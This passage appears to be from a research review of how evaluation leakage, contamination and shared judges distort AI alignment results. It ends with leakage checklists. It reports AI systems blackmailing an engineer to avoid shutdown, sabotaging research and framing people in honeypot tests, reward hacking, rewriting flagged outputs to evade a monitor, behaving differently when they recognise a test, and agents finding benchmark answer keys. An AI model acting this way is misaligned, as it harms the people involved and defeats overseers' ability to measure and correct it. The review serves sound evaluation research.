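Errors among the highest-scoring outputs do the most damage. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) compared proxies that reversed the ranking of either the best or the worst answers. With the best answers reversed, results looked acceptable under light optimisation and collapsed under heavier optimisation. Ranking the best answers correctly was enough to guide training well.

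*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example of how a rare output can exploit such an error. A model has three possible outputs:

| Output | Probability | True acceptability | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

Across the model's ordinary outputs, the correlation between reward and acceptability is 0.88. If a developer samples four outputs and keeps the one with the highest reward, average acceptability rises from 0.74 to 0.84. With 100 samples, it drops to 0.47, because the samples usually include output C, which always has the highest reward.

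Developers can collect fresh ratings and retrain the reward model, but the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that each round helps less than the last. This agrees with a calculation by Gao and colleagues, in which splitting the same amount of optimisation into *k* rounds adds β*d* log *k* to the gold score. Going from two rounds to four therefore adds only as much as going from one to two. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that earlier research often takes the reward model as given, without examining how much optimisation its preference data can support. Developers cannot tell when to stop from the reward score alone, since it keeps rising after the gold score peaks.

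### A toxicity filter that was also the yardstick

*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) applied Perspective API, a widely used classifier of toxic comments, both to remove documents from a language model's training data and to score the model's text. The study also included human ratings. Without filtering, 44% of non-toxic prompts led to at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts. The strictest filter, which kept 22% of the documents, reduced this to 17%.

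Welbl and colleagues were aware of the risk. For another method, which rejected toxic outputs as the model produced them, they trained a separate classifier so that Perspective API would not both filter and evaluate the outputs. They also had people rate 300 continuations for each setting. The human ratings improved too, and methods with better automatic scores generally had better human ones, so the progress was real despite the reuse.

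After strong detoxification, however, the remaining high scores were much less informative, and people disagreed with most of the classifier's confident toxicity ratings. Of the strictly filtered model's continuations that the classifier scored above 0.5, 30.2% contained the word "gay".

When a method makes toxic text rarer, a larger share of a detector's flags are false alarms, even if the detector played no part in training. Suppose a detector flags 90% of toxic texts and 1% of harmless ones. If 20% of texts are toxic, about 96% of its flags are correct. If only 1% are toxic, fewer than half of its flags are correct.

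Filtering also passed the classifier's biases on to the model. The model became worse at predicting text in general, and especially text about or by marginalised groups. An evaluation with the same classifier would not reveal this damage. The classifier also misjudged the toxicity that remained after strict filtering. It flagged continuations as toxic for 22% of prompts in African-American English and 14% of prompts in White-aligned English, while human ratings showed no clear difference between the two groups of prompts.

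### Judges related to the source of the training data

A judge can be biased towards a model it did not help train. Developers often train a small model on answers written by a large one, then have a large model judge the small model. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) investigates what happens when the model that wrote the answers is related to the judge.

GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. Two smaller models, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B, were then trained separately on each set of answers. The three large models judged the resulting models against each other on two sets of open-ended questions, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0.

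Let WR(*i*, *j*) be the share of comparisons that the student of model *i* wins when model *j* is the judge. The student's relative advantage when its own teacher judges is

[WR(*i*, *i*) − *A*] / *A*, where *A* = ½[WR(*i*, *i*) + WR(*i*, *j*)].

The preference leakage score is the average of this advantage and the corresponding one for the student of model *j*. For the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, the score was 23.6%. If the two students were equally good, this score would mean that each won about 62% of comparisons judged by its own teacher and 38% of those judged by the other's teacher.

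Li and colleagues used this pair to test how the relationship between the writer and the judge affects the score:

| Relationship | Preference leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Writer trained on the judge's answers | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo | 8.9% |
| Same family but an older series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.8% |

The judges in the last row were also weaker models, so their lower score may partly reflect less reliable judgements.

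Leakage also depended on how the student learned from the teacher. With the same model as teacher and judge, the score fell to 5.2% when the student learned from the teacher's preferences between pairs of answers, and to −2.7% when the student had only four of the teacher's answers in its prompt. When only part of the training data came from the teacher, leakage shrank roughly in proportion, with no threshold below which it disappeared.

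Much of the bias appears to come from style. The judges were poor at recognising their own students' answers, but a small classifier trained to tell three students apart identified which one had written an answer 82.4% of the time. In a later test with a newer Gemini judge, the score for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0% when another model rewrote the answers to remove stylistic features.

Every large score in the main experiment involved Gemini. For GPT-4o and Llama, the scores were −0.1% with Mistral students and 1.7% with Qwen students. These low scores don't prove that GPT-4o and Llama are fair judges, because the score measures how far two judges disagree in favour of their own students. If both judges prefer the same style, the score can be close to zero even if people would judge differently. A second judge from another company is therefore not necessarily independent.

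Evidence from public leaderboards is limited. Li and colleagues found that three Vicuna models, which they count as students of GPT-4, ranked an average of 1.33 places higher on a leaderboard judged by GPT-4 than on one based on human votes.

### The reward model that graded ICM's assistant

This problem is relevant to the largest experiment with ICM, the label-search method described earlier. Wen and colleagues used a variant of ICM to label 5,000 pairs of responses with a pretrained version of Claude 4 Sonnet. They trained a reward model on these labels and used it to train a chat assistant. A second assistant, also based on Claude 4 Sonnet, learned from a reward model trained on production-grade human labels.

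Another reward model, which Anthropic had built on Claude 4 Opus for production use, graded both assistants. The ICM assistant matched the other on average, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and coding. It also learned about 2.5 times as fast on chat.

The grader did not supply the reward for either assistant, so this was not direct reuse. A general preference for Claude's style would help both assistants about equally. But the overlap could still favour one over the other, and the net direction is unclear. ICM's labels reflect the judgement of pretrained Claude 4 Sonnet, which a reward model built on Claude 4 Opus may share, and this would help the ICM assistant. The second assistant would benefit if the grader learned from human labels similar to those behind that assistant.

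Li and colleagues' results suggest how much this might matter. Their highest leakage scores came from student models that imitated answers written by the judge or a closely related model. The ICM assistant learned from preferences instead, and Li and colleagues found only 5.2% leakage with that kind of training, even when the judge had supplied the preferences.

The ICM assistant did better on chat and safety, where there is often no single right answer. This is what one would expect if the grader's preferences were similar to ICM's, because Li and colleagues found more leakage on subjective questions and the least on mathematics. Wen and colleagues offer another explanation, that the human labels were probably better for mathematics and coding. Blind human ratings of the two assistants would help decide between these explanations. ICM's results on GSM8K and the other labelled benchmarks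 do not depend on any reward model.

### Detectors and labels with the same shortcut

Detectors and labels can share errors even if they come from unrelated systems. Hallucination detectors, for example, are meant to flag answers in which a language model states something false. To test them cheaply, researchers often label answers automatically by comparing them with reference answers.

A common measure for this is ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. Suppose the reference is "Paris" and the model answers "The capital of France is Paris". The shared sequence is one word long, which is all of the reference but only a sixth of the answer. The resulting F1 score, which combines the two shares, is

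2 · 1 · (1/6) / (1 + 1/6) ≈ 0.29.

With a common cut-off of 0.3, this correct answer counts as a hallucination. Some detectors make the same mistake because they flag answers to which the model assigned a low probability. Each additional word lowers that probability, so longer answers are more likely to be flagged. The evaluation then counts the flagged answer as a successful detection, even though the answer is correct.

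Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) prove in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* that such shared errors bias AUROC, while independent errors only add noise and pull it towards 0.5. For example, if half of the answers are correct and a random 10% of the labels in each class are wrong, a true AUROC of 0.80 appears as 0.74. Independent errors affect all detectors' scores in the same way, so the detectors' ranking stays the same on average, but shared errors can change it.

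Santilli and colleagues tested eight detection methods with seven ways of labelling answers. Answer length alone was a competitive detector when the labels came from word overlap or similar measures, but it came last when a language model judged the answers. The language-model judges agreed best with human annotators on a sample of 450 answers.

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) re-scored existing detectors with GPT-4o mini as the judge. The table gives the AUROC of four of them on Mistral 7B's answers to questions from Google searches. Semantic entropy was the most stable of the four:

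| Detector | ROUGE labels | Judge's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Effective rank | 0.925 | 0.678 |
| Eigenscore | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 |

The paper's headline figure, a 45.9% drop, is for the first row and is calculated relative to the lower score. Relative to the original score, the drop is 31%. Some detectors did better with the judge's labels when tested on Llama's answers.

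Length probably explains much of the difference. Eigenscore's correlation with answer length was 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral. In another test, the researchers repeated the sentences in Mistral's answers without adding any information. With four repetitions, measured AUROC on the Google questions rose from 0.852 to 0.964.

Answer length can also be a real sign of error. With the judge's labels, average answer length alone reached an AUROC of 0.72 for Llama and 0.71 for Mistral, close to several of the more complex detectors. This result is more favourable to length than Santilli and colleagues' result, perhaps because the models and prompts differed. *HalluCXR* (2026) found that length predicted hallucinations in descriptions of chest X-rays with an AUROC of 0.782. On narrow questions with uniformly short answers, length was no better than chance.

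Researchers can check whether a detector has learned more than answer length by comparing answers of similar length. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) divided a detector's test outputs into four length bands and found AUROCs from 0.955 to 0.980.

Replacing ROUGE with a judge reduces the problem of length but may introduce another bias that the detector and the evaluation share. Santilli and colleagues warn that if a detector and a judge use the same language model, their errors are likely to be correlated. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) found a related bias, in which detectors based on language models scored better against labels from language models than against clean labels.

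### Monitoring signals that entered training

AI developers also monitor the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. In a later revision of its system card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic stated that it had continued not to train on this reasoning. In April 2026, however, Anthropic disclosed in its alignment risk update for Claude Mythos Preview that a technical error had given reward code access to the model's reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. The error also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. When rewards can depend on a model's reasoning, reasoning that looks harmless is weaker evidence that the model is harmless.

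Anthropic is uncertain how much the error changed the final model's reasoning. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes an earlier error that exposed the reasoning in less than 0.01% of samples for Opus 4.6. The post also notes that Anthropic's safety case for Mythos Preview did not rely much on monitoring the chain of thought.

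Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that inspecting 100 random inputs to the reward code would probably have revealed the larger error. If 8% of inputs are faulty, the chance that a random sample of 100 contains none of them is 0.92^100, or about 0.02%. The same inspection would find an error affecting 0.01% of inputs only about 1% of the time. For rare errors, Redwood Research suggests changing only the reasoning in many episodes and checking whether the reward changes, which applies the label-changing test to a monitoring signal.

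Anthropic states that it does not train directly on the verdicts of its monitors and alignment audits, which it treats as a test set. If they reveal a problem, it builds a simple evaluation that reproduces the problem and uses that evaluation as a validation set. It takes the training data for the fix from a third source. The monitors still influence training indirectly, because their findings determine which problems Anthropic tries to fix.

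### The case for a shared judge

Keeping judges fully separate is expensive, while a single judge can score thousands of outputs cheaply. Judges also often agree with people. Li and colleagues cite a rank correlation of 96.7% between Arena-Hard's automatic ranking of models and a ranking based on human votes. In *The Illusion of Progress*, the judge's agreement with human annotators was 0.72, against 0.14 for ROUGE, on 200 answers chosen to include cases where the judge and ROUGE conflicted. Welbl and colleagues' human raters confirmed that their methods reduced toxicity, even though the same classifier had been used for both filtering and evaluation. A shared judge is reasonable for rough comparisons during development.

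But agreement measured before training covers only the outputs that existed then, so the judge may still be wrong about outputs that training selected because the judge scored them highly. In the example with three outputs, the correlation of 0.88 did not predict what would happen with 100 samples. A high correlation across many models can also mask a judge's bias toward the few that learned from models related to it.

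Anthropic tested how well its training monitor withstands attempts to evade it. The monitor reliably detected about 90% of realistic reward hacks, which are ways of getting a high score without doing the task properly. Anthropic then had Mythos Preview rewrite the detected examples to make them harder to spot. After one attempt, the monitor still caught every example often enough to raise a severe alarm. When Mythos Preview had up to 50 attempts and could see the monitor's reasoning between them, about 40% of the examples were no longer caught often enough to raise that alarm.

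Anthropic considers the second test unrealistically harsh because it does not train against this monitor. A team that does train against its monitor is closer to the harsh case. To find out how much the monitor now misses, the team needs new human ratings of the final model's outputs, including those the monitor did not flag.

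## Training data that resembles the test, and models that recognise it

A team can keep the labels out of its own experiment and still test a model that was already trained on the answers. Language models learn from large collections of web text, and then from data that developers write for particular purposes. Either source may contain the test questions, rewordings of them, practice examples of the same kind of task, or good human answers to similar questions.

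### Test items and close copies

Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. If a model has memorised a share *c* of the test and would get a share *a* of the rest right by itself, its score is

*c* + (1 − *c*) · *a*.

A model that is 70% accurate and has memorised a tenth of the test scores 73%.

Contamination can distort performance gap recovered (PGR) more severely. Suppose the teacher is 60% accurate, the student 70% and the ceiling 80%, so PGR is 50%. Then suppose the large model behind both the student and the ceiling has memorised a fifth of the test, while the small teacher has memorised none of it. If the student still has the memorised answers after training on weak labels, it scores 76% and the ceiling 84%, so PGR rises to 67% even though the method has not improved.

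The label-changing condition does not reveal this leak, because reversing the labels in the team's file has no effect on answers the model memorised months earlier. To detect the leak this way, someone would have to change the labels before pretraining.

Close copies are also hard to find. A search for "The Danube flows through Vienna" misses "Vienna lies on the Danube". Dates can give a firmer guarantee that a model has not seen the test. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested ways of training Claude models to behave well in a set of fictional dilemmas that Anthropic had published in 2025. The experiments used Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, whose pretraining ended before the dilemmas were published, so neither model could have read about them in that publication, though later models may have.

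### Practice on the same kind of task

A model can also gain an advantage on a benchmark by training on the same type of question, without seeing the benchmark's own questions. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) calls this training on the test task. Some developers add instructions and answers to their pretraining data. Others, including the developers of Llama 3, have used benchmark scores to help choose their pretraining mix. The benchmark then influences the model even if none of its questions are in the data.

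Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested 56 base models, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, on GSM8K and on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions about many subjects. They divided the models at November 2023, around when developers' technical reports started to mention such practices, and fitted the equation

*A* = α · max(0, log *C* − *c*_e) + θ*N* + *r*.

*A* is a model's accuracy, *C* the computation used in pretraining, *r* the accuracy of random guessing, and *c*_e the point on the log scale at which models begin to do better than guessing. *N* is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average advantage at equal computation.

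To adjust for practice, the researchers fine-tuned all 56 models on the same data: about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU, and about 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. They also checked the adjustment by creating an unfair advantage. They fine-tuned copies of older models on this data, compared them with the originals, and then fine-tuned both groups. The table gives θ in percentage points.

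| Comparison | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Newer models against older ones | 7.3 | 19.1 |
| The same, after equal fine-tuning | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Older models with practice against older models without | 8.6 | 22.3 |
| The same, after equal fine-tuning | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The newer models' advantage nearly vanished, mainly because fine-tuning helped the older models much more. Accuracy still rose with computation after fine-tuning, so it had not simply made all the models alike.

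Memorised test questions could also have produced the original gap, but another experiment makes this less likely. The usual procedure for two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, checks which answer the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question. Newer models had no significant advantage under this procedure. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues rewrote the same questions in MMLU's format, with four listed options, newer models had an advantage about as large as on MMLU. A model that had memorised the answers should have done well in both formats.

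Some of the elicitation experiments described earlier may have succeeded partly because of such practice, since they used GSM8K and Llama 3 models. If pretraining has prepared a model for a task, a prompt with a few randomly labelled examples may be enough to bring out most of the model's ability. The same method could achieve much less on a task the model has never practised.

### Human answers in the pretraining data

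The widest overlap comes from general pretraining data, even when it contains no benchmark. Burns and colleagues warn of this "pretraining leakage" in their weak-to-strong study. Their models' pretraining data probably included many questions like those in the tests, from forums for instance, along with answers from people who knew the subject. The weak teacher's labels then only have to direct the student towards knowledge that people have already written down.

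A future model might know things that no person has written down. For example, it might learn by trial and error which kinds of program hide a dangerous flaw, without reading an expert's correct verdict on them. Getting it to report this knowledge could be harder than getting GPT-4 to answer school science questions. Burns and colleagues therefore think their results may be too optimistic. They also suspect that this inflates the results of prompting more than those of fine-tuning, because prompting may work especially well on tasks that the model has often seen people do.

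Such exposure is harmless if the claim is that a method brings out what a model knows about school science, but it weakens the claim that the method would work on questions beyond human knowledge. In the test, the model had help from pretraining that it would not have in real use.

Researchers cannot filter this help out without removing much of what makes the model capable. Burns and colleagues instead ran a small test with image models. Their strong student had learned from images without category labels, yet it outperformed the weak classifier that taught it. Elicitation can therefore work without earlier exposure to the answers, at least for image categories. But people recognise those categories easily, so the test does not cover the case that most worries Burns and colleagues.

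### Training on cases like the test

Kutasov and colleagues have most clearly measured the effect of training a model on data that closely resembles an alignment team's own test. The test consists of honeypots, which are scenarios designed to elicit misbehaviour. In the best-known one, a model reads company emails that reveal an engineer is about to shut it down and contain evidence of the engineer's affair. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the work, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the engineer in up to 96% of cases. The main measure was the average rate of misbehaviour across three honeypots, which involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

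As a first remedy, the team had Claude write tens of thousands of new scenarios with the same structure, in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. They used a language model judge to keep only the responses in which the model did not take the unethical option, which left about 10,000 transcripts. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on these transcripts had surprisingly little effect.

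Next, the team generated the responses with added instructions in the prompt, such as to operate openly and respect human decisions, and deleted the instructions before training. The responses now tended to discuss why the tempting action would be wrong, and training on them worked much better.

The other approach used a dataset called "difficult advice", which looked quite different. In it, a user faces the dilemma and asks for help, and the assistant only gives advice in a chat. In one example, the security architect of a power grid asks whether to let automated defences act more often without human approval. Claude drafted each response, then rewrote it to follow Anthropic's constitution, a document describing how Claude should think and behave.

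| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Size in tokens | Bad behaviour on honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| No additional training | None | 22% |
| Similar honeypots, filtered responses | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar honeypots, responses that discuss ethics | About 29 million | About 3% |
| The same, with more data | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Difficult advice | 3 million | About 1% |
| Difficult advice without the final rewriting | Not stated | 19% |

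The last successful honeypot dataset and the advice dataset did equally well on the honeypots. But on Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers many kinds of misbehaviour, training on similar honeypots did not reduce misalignment, while the model trained on difficult advice had the best overall score of those compared. Kutasov and colleagues call training on similar cases risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general.

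Other training data very different from the test also helped. It consisted of documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave admirably, none of which targeted the honeypots. Training on a large set of these texts reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a separate experiment with a smaller model, the improvement from constitutional documents lasted through later reinforcement learning and also appeared on a lightweight version of the audit.

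Anthropic's released models show a similar contrast. Only Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 were trained on the synthetic honeypots. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations far from its training data it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on the honeypots. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments because the two models differ in many other ways.

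### How independent was the better dataset?

The advice dataset was further from the test than the honeypot dataset, but the test still influenced it. The process for writing the advice scenarios began with a description of the behaviour that worried the team, a model taking extreme action to advance its own interests. The team also tried many versions of its datasets and compared their scores on the honeypots, which made the honeypots a validation set. The 1% result may therefore be slightly too good, as the best of many results can be. The broader audit is better evidence, although it came from the same company.

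The comparison also doesn't show how much of the advice data's advantage came from being less like the test. Without the final rewriting, the advice data barely helped, at 19%. The paper describes no similar step for the honeypot responses, so the two datasets differed in how carefully the responses were prepared, as well as in how closely they resembled the test. Applying the same rewriting to the honeypot responses would help separate these explanations.

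Even so, the main warning holds regardless of why the advice data worked. A reader who saw only the honeypot scores would have concluded that training on similar honeypots had made the model far safer.

### Answers found during the test

A model with internet access can find answers during the test that it never saw in training. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) examined the logs of search agents working on the benchmarks Humanity's Last Exam, SimpleQA and GPQA. For about 3% of questions, the agents found the benchmark and its correct answers on the dataset-sharing site Hugging Face. The agents often mentioned the discovery in their written reasoning.

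After Han and colleagues blocked the site, accuracy on the affected questions fell by about 15%. If this means percentage points, the effect on the whole benchmark is only about half a point, because about 3% of the questions were affected. Han and colleagues point out that one point can change the ranking on Humanity's Last Exam, where leading models have similar scores. Their further tests suggest that other websites also supply answers, so blocking one site does not solve the problem.

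Looking things up is a normal part of a search agent's work, and users want it to find correct answers. The benchmark result is misleading because a real user's new question usually has no answer key online. This leak is easier to find than memorisation because the logs record each page the agent retrieved.

Search could also affect alignment evaluations where nobody has written down the correct response. An agent that looks up an unusual scenario may find the paper that introduced it, read what the researchers count as misbehaviour, and act differently as a result.

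### When the model recognises the test

The leaks described so far give a method or model information about the answers, whereas a model that recognises an evaluation has information about its situation.

This calls for a different version of the label-changing condition. Let *x* be a task and *e* and *d* two sets of surrounding details, one typical of evaluations and one of real use. If the details have no bearing on the right action, a model's probability of taking each action *a* should be the same:

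P(*a* | *x*, *e*) = P(*a* | *x*, *d*).

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel*, works out how far behaviour can differ when this condition fails. Let *R* be the regime, either evaluation or deployment, and *Z* everything the model observes. The mutual information *I*(*Z*; *R*) measures how much the observations reveal about the regime. If the harm from an action lies between 0 and *B*, then

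|average harm in evaluation − average harm in deployment| ≤ *B* · √(2 · *I*(*Z*; *R*)).

The model can learn about the regime only from what it observes, so its actions cannot carry more information about the regime than *Z* does. If *Z* carries little, the model's actions have similar probabilities in both regimes and therefore cause similar average harm. This last step requires a given action to be equally harmful in both regimes, but Santos-Grueiro lets the harm depend on the regime. The constant in the formula also assumes that the regimes are equally likely and that information is measured in nats.

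Even weak clues can let a model misbehave more often in deployment than in tests. Suppose a model can use its observations to tell tests from deployment correctly 60% of the time. The observations then carry about 0.02 nats of information, and the bound allows the rate of harmful actions to differ by 20 percentage points between tests and deployment. A model could reach this difference by misbehaving whenever it guesses "deployment", which would happen in 60% of real cases and 40% of tests. At 90% accuracy, the same strategy gives a difference of 80 points, close to the bound of 86.

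The bound is an upper limit, so it does not show that any particular model behaves this way. A model may recognise a test and do what it would have done anyway. Researchers also cannot easily calculate *I*(*Z*; *R*) for long conversations. The formula is mainly useful for showing why more test cases do not help if each one contains the same clues.

### Trying to make a model blind to the regime

Santos-Grueiro also tried to remove information about the regime from the model. During fine-tuning, a small probe learned to predict the regime from the final layer's activations, while the model learned to perform its task and make the probe fail. The experiments used one Qwen model and one Llama model, with three artificial stand-ins for evaluation and deployment. In the first, the models agreed with a false claim when speaking to a flat-earther; in the second, they wrote insecure code when the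 prompt gave a certain year; and in the third, they revealed a secret in a debugging mode.

The Qwen model stopped revealing the secret once the pressure against the probe was strong enough, and the probe's accuracy fell to chance at about the same point. Qwen kept writing insecure code at every setting. In the Llama model, bad behaviour disappeared at moderate pressure in all three cases but returned when the pressure increased.

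A probe's failure to tell the two regimes apart was not a reliable sign of good behaviour either. Qwen still agreed with the flat-earther after the probe had failed. The model had been trained against that same probe, so this is another case of a reused detector. Each experiment measured bad behaviour with a single fixed prompt, so the results show what can happen but don't measure how often it does.

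Santos-Grueiro recommends adding audits of a model's internals to tests of its behaviour. An auditor would train a probe to distinguish evaluations from real use and report its accuracy. High accuracy would show that the information is available to the model, but not that it changes the model's actions.

### What developers have measured

*Can you just train models not to scheme?*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed evaluation awareness in 54 to 80% of cases. Pan, writing on the Alignment Forum, notes that the model mentioned being tested much more often than Claude Sonnet 4 did, and that this seems to have made it appear better behaved.

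Anthropic's researchers tested whether recognising a test affects the model's behaviour by changing its internal activations. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, they found internal features that became active during the blackmail scenario and seemed to represent its artificial nature. When they suppressed such features, the model mentioned being tested much less often and in some cases misbehaved more. It remained at least as aligned as earlier Claude models, so recognition probably explains only part of its improvement. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, another FAR.AI talk, reports that the effect runs in both directions, and that covert harmful behaviour falls when researchers strengthen the awareness. However, changing activations can have side effects, so these results do not show exactly how the model would behave if it believed a scenario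 was real.

Sonnet 4.5 was also one of the two models trained on synthetic honeypots. That training may have taught it to recognise honeypots as well as respond to them. The timing is consistent with this, but Kutasov and colleagues' experiments did not isolate the effect.

Training aimed at good behaviour can raise a model's awareness of its situation even when it uses other data. The first FAR.AI talk describes deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about written rules before acting. This method reduced scheming by OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini by a factor of 30, but the models' awareness of their situation increased during the same training. Some of the reduction may therefore occur only in situations that look like tests.

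The latest system cards, the safety reports developers publish with new models, give no evidence that the problem is shrinking. In June 2026, Anthropic described Claude Mythos 5's rates of evaluation awareness and reasoning about being graded as significant and "not always verbalized". It also found that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being evaluated significantly more often than earlier Anthropic models did.

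OpenAI uses the broader term metagaming for reasoning about oversight or feedback outside the scenario a task presents, including how training rewards an answer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) treats metagaming in evaluations and in training separately. The model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, showed more signs of evaluation awareness in November 2026, according to the system card as reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The two models performed similarly on most alignment evaluations. Mowshowitz argues that similar scores indicate a decline in alignment, because evaluations become more misleading over time.

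How often a model mentions being tested is also an uncertain measure of how often it recognises a test, because a fall could mean either that it recognises fewer tests or that it no longer mentions them. OpenAI gives this ambiguity as a reason to study metagaming throughout training.

Recognition can also make a model look worse. Kutasov and colleagues think Claude treated the blackmail prompt as the start of a dramatic story and acted as AIs do in science fiction. In one honeypot, Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. An artificial scenario can therefore overstate misbehaviour in one model and hide it in another that has learned to treat such scenarios as tests.

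### When training near the test is legitimate

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues regard training on the test task as acceptable, or at least unavoidable. Developers want models to be good at answering questions, and practice is a reasonable way to improve them. Kutasov and colleagues likewise think it sensible to train directly on a narrow problem, such as one known way of bypassing a model's safeguards. New examples of the same technique are then a fair test of the claim that the model resists it.

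Blackmail was different because the team used the honeypots to test for a general willingness to harm people in pursuit of a goal. Once a model has trained on near copies of the honeypots, its score mostly measures how it handles such scenarios and provides little evidence about the general tendency.

Giving every model equal practice, the remedy that worked for MMLU, would not help here. It makes a comparison of abilities fairer because practice brings out what each model can do, but an alignment evaluation usually measures what a model does without such practice. Fine-tuning every model not to blackmail anyone would bring all their scores close to zero and erase the differences that researchers wanted to measure.

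A developer who trains on data that resembles a test should therefore disclose this for each released model, as Kutasov and colleagues do, and support any broader claim with an evaluation that influenced neither the training data nor the choice between datasets. New items from the same generator are not enough, since they share its patterns, as the out-of-distribution tests of the automated researchers showed. The developer also has to rule out the possibility that training mainly made the model better at recognising tests. One way is to repeat the evaluation after removing the details that reveal it as a test, or while suppressing the model's internal signs of recognition, and report how much of the improvement remains.

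## Checks for leakage in an alignment paper

Most of the leaks described so far can't be seen in a finished paper, which typically reports a final score and a short account of the method. To find them, an author or reviewer has to ask how the team made each choice and, where possible, rerun the code. No existing checklist covers all the ways information can leak, but three published tools cover some of them.

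### Three existing instruments

Kapoor and Narayanan introduced model info sheets together with their survey of leakage. The researcher has to show that there is no leakage by answering 21 questions, which add up to three arguments: the test data did not interact with the training data at any step, every input to the model is legitimate, and the test set comes from the population that the claim is about. They note that most papers in machine-learning-based science make none of these arguments, although some partly address the first by reporting a score on separate data.

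The *REFORMS* checklist, which 19 researchers from several disciplines published in *Science Advances* in 2024, is broader. Its 32 items, in eight sections, cover everything from a study's goals to the limits of its findings. In the three items on leakage, authors show that preprocessing and modelling used only the training data, explain how they handled duplicates and dependent samples, and argue that each input is legitimate. In the modelling section, they describe how they selected the reported model and tuned its hyperparameters, and explain why their baselines are appropriate.

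Both instruments are meant for studies that use a model's performance as evidence for a scientific claim. REFORMS excludes research on machine learning methods, which includes most alignment papers, though it says parts of it should be useful there. This leaves a gap for unsupervised methods. A team that trains without labels and then picks a checkpoint by validation accuracy can complete the leakage section honestly, because it never used the test set. The team reports its choice of checkpoint under model selection, where using labelled validation data looks like good practice.

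*Questionable Practices in Machine Learning* (Leech, Vazquez and colleagues, 2024) catalogues 44 practices, most of which involve contamination, cherry-picking or misreporting, and notes whether each could plausibly happen by accident. Several match ways that information leaks in alignment research. "Golden seed" means training with many random seeds and keeping the best, which in one case produced a spurious gain of 1.82% on ImageNet from 10,000 seeds. "Baseline nerfing" means tuning competing methods less than one's own. The catalogue focuses on language models and public benchmarks, and none of its entries covers using the same detector to train and evaluate a model.

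### Do such forms catch errors?

There is little direct evidence on how well info sheets catch leaks. Kapoor and Narayanan applied their sheets to the four flawed civil war papers and concluded that the sheets would have exposed the leak in each. In the 2022 preprint, they add that nobody could have caught these errors by reading the papers. But they already knew what the errors were, so the exercise does not show how many leaks the sheets would miss or how often they would raise false alarms. Two of the four teams had inherited data in which others had already filled in the missing values, and these teams might have answered the sheets' questions wrongly in good faith. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that wrong answers could falsely reassure reviewers, and that nobody can verify the answers without the code and data.

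There is better evidence that checklists change what researchers share. According to REFORMS, about half of the papers submitted to the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2018 came with code and data. After the conference introduced a checklist in 2019, the proportion rose to over 75%, although sharing remained optional. Some of the increase might have happened without the checklist, and shared code can still contain a leak. Promises to share data later are much less reliable. REFORMS cites a study in which researchers had promised data on request for 1,792 biomedical papers but provided none for 1,669 of them.

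### Seven checks

The checks below combine written answers with reruns. They are listed roughly in order of how much work they take, and the estimates of work assume a project with small open models.

| Check | Leak it catches | Leak it misses | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Statement of every label use | Choices that the team knows it made with labels | Labels that entered through inherited data or settings | Hours, if the team kept notes |
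| 2. Random and untrained baselines with the same choices | A score that comes mainly from choosing a sign, layer or prompt | Leaks that only a trained method can exploit | Hours |
| 3. Rerun with permitted selection only | Gains from choosing checkpoints, layers or seeds with labels | Label information in the data | Hours with saved checkpoints, days without |
| 4. Changing the labels before preprocessing | Any automated use of withheld labels, including to form groups | Human choices already written into the code; memorised answers | Several full runs |
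| 5. Detector or judge never used in development | Outputs that merely pass the reused detector | Errors that both detectors share | Days, mostly for human ratings |
| 6. Sealed test set, scored once | Fitting the test set through repeated scoring | Shortcuts in old and new items alike; choices made with validation labels | Days to weeks |
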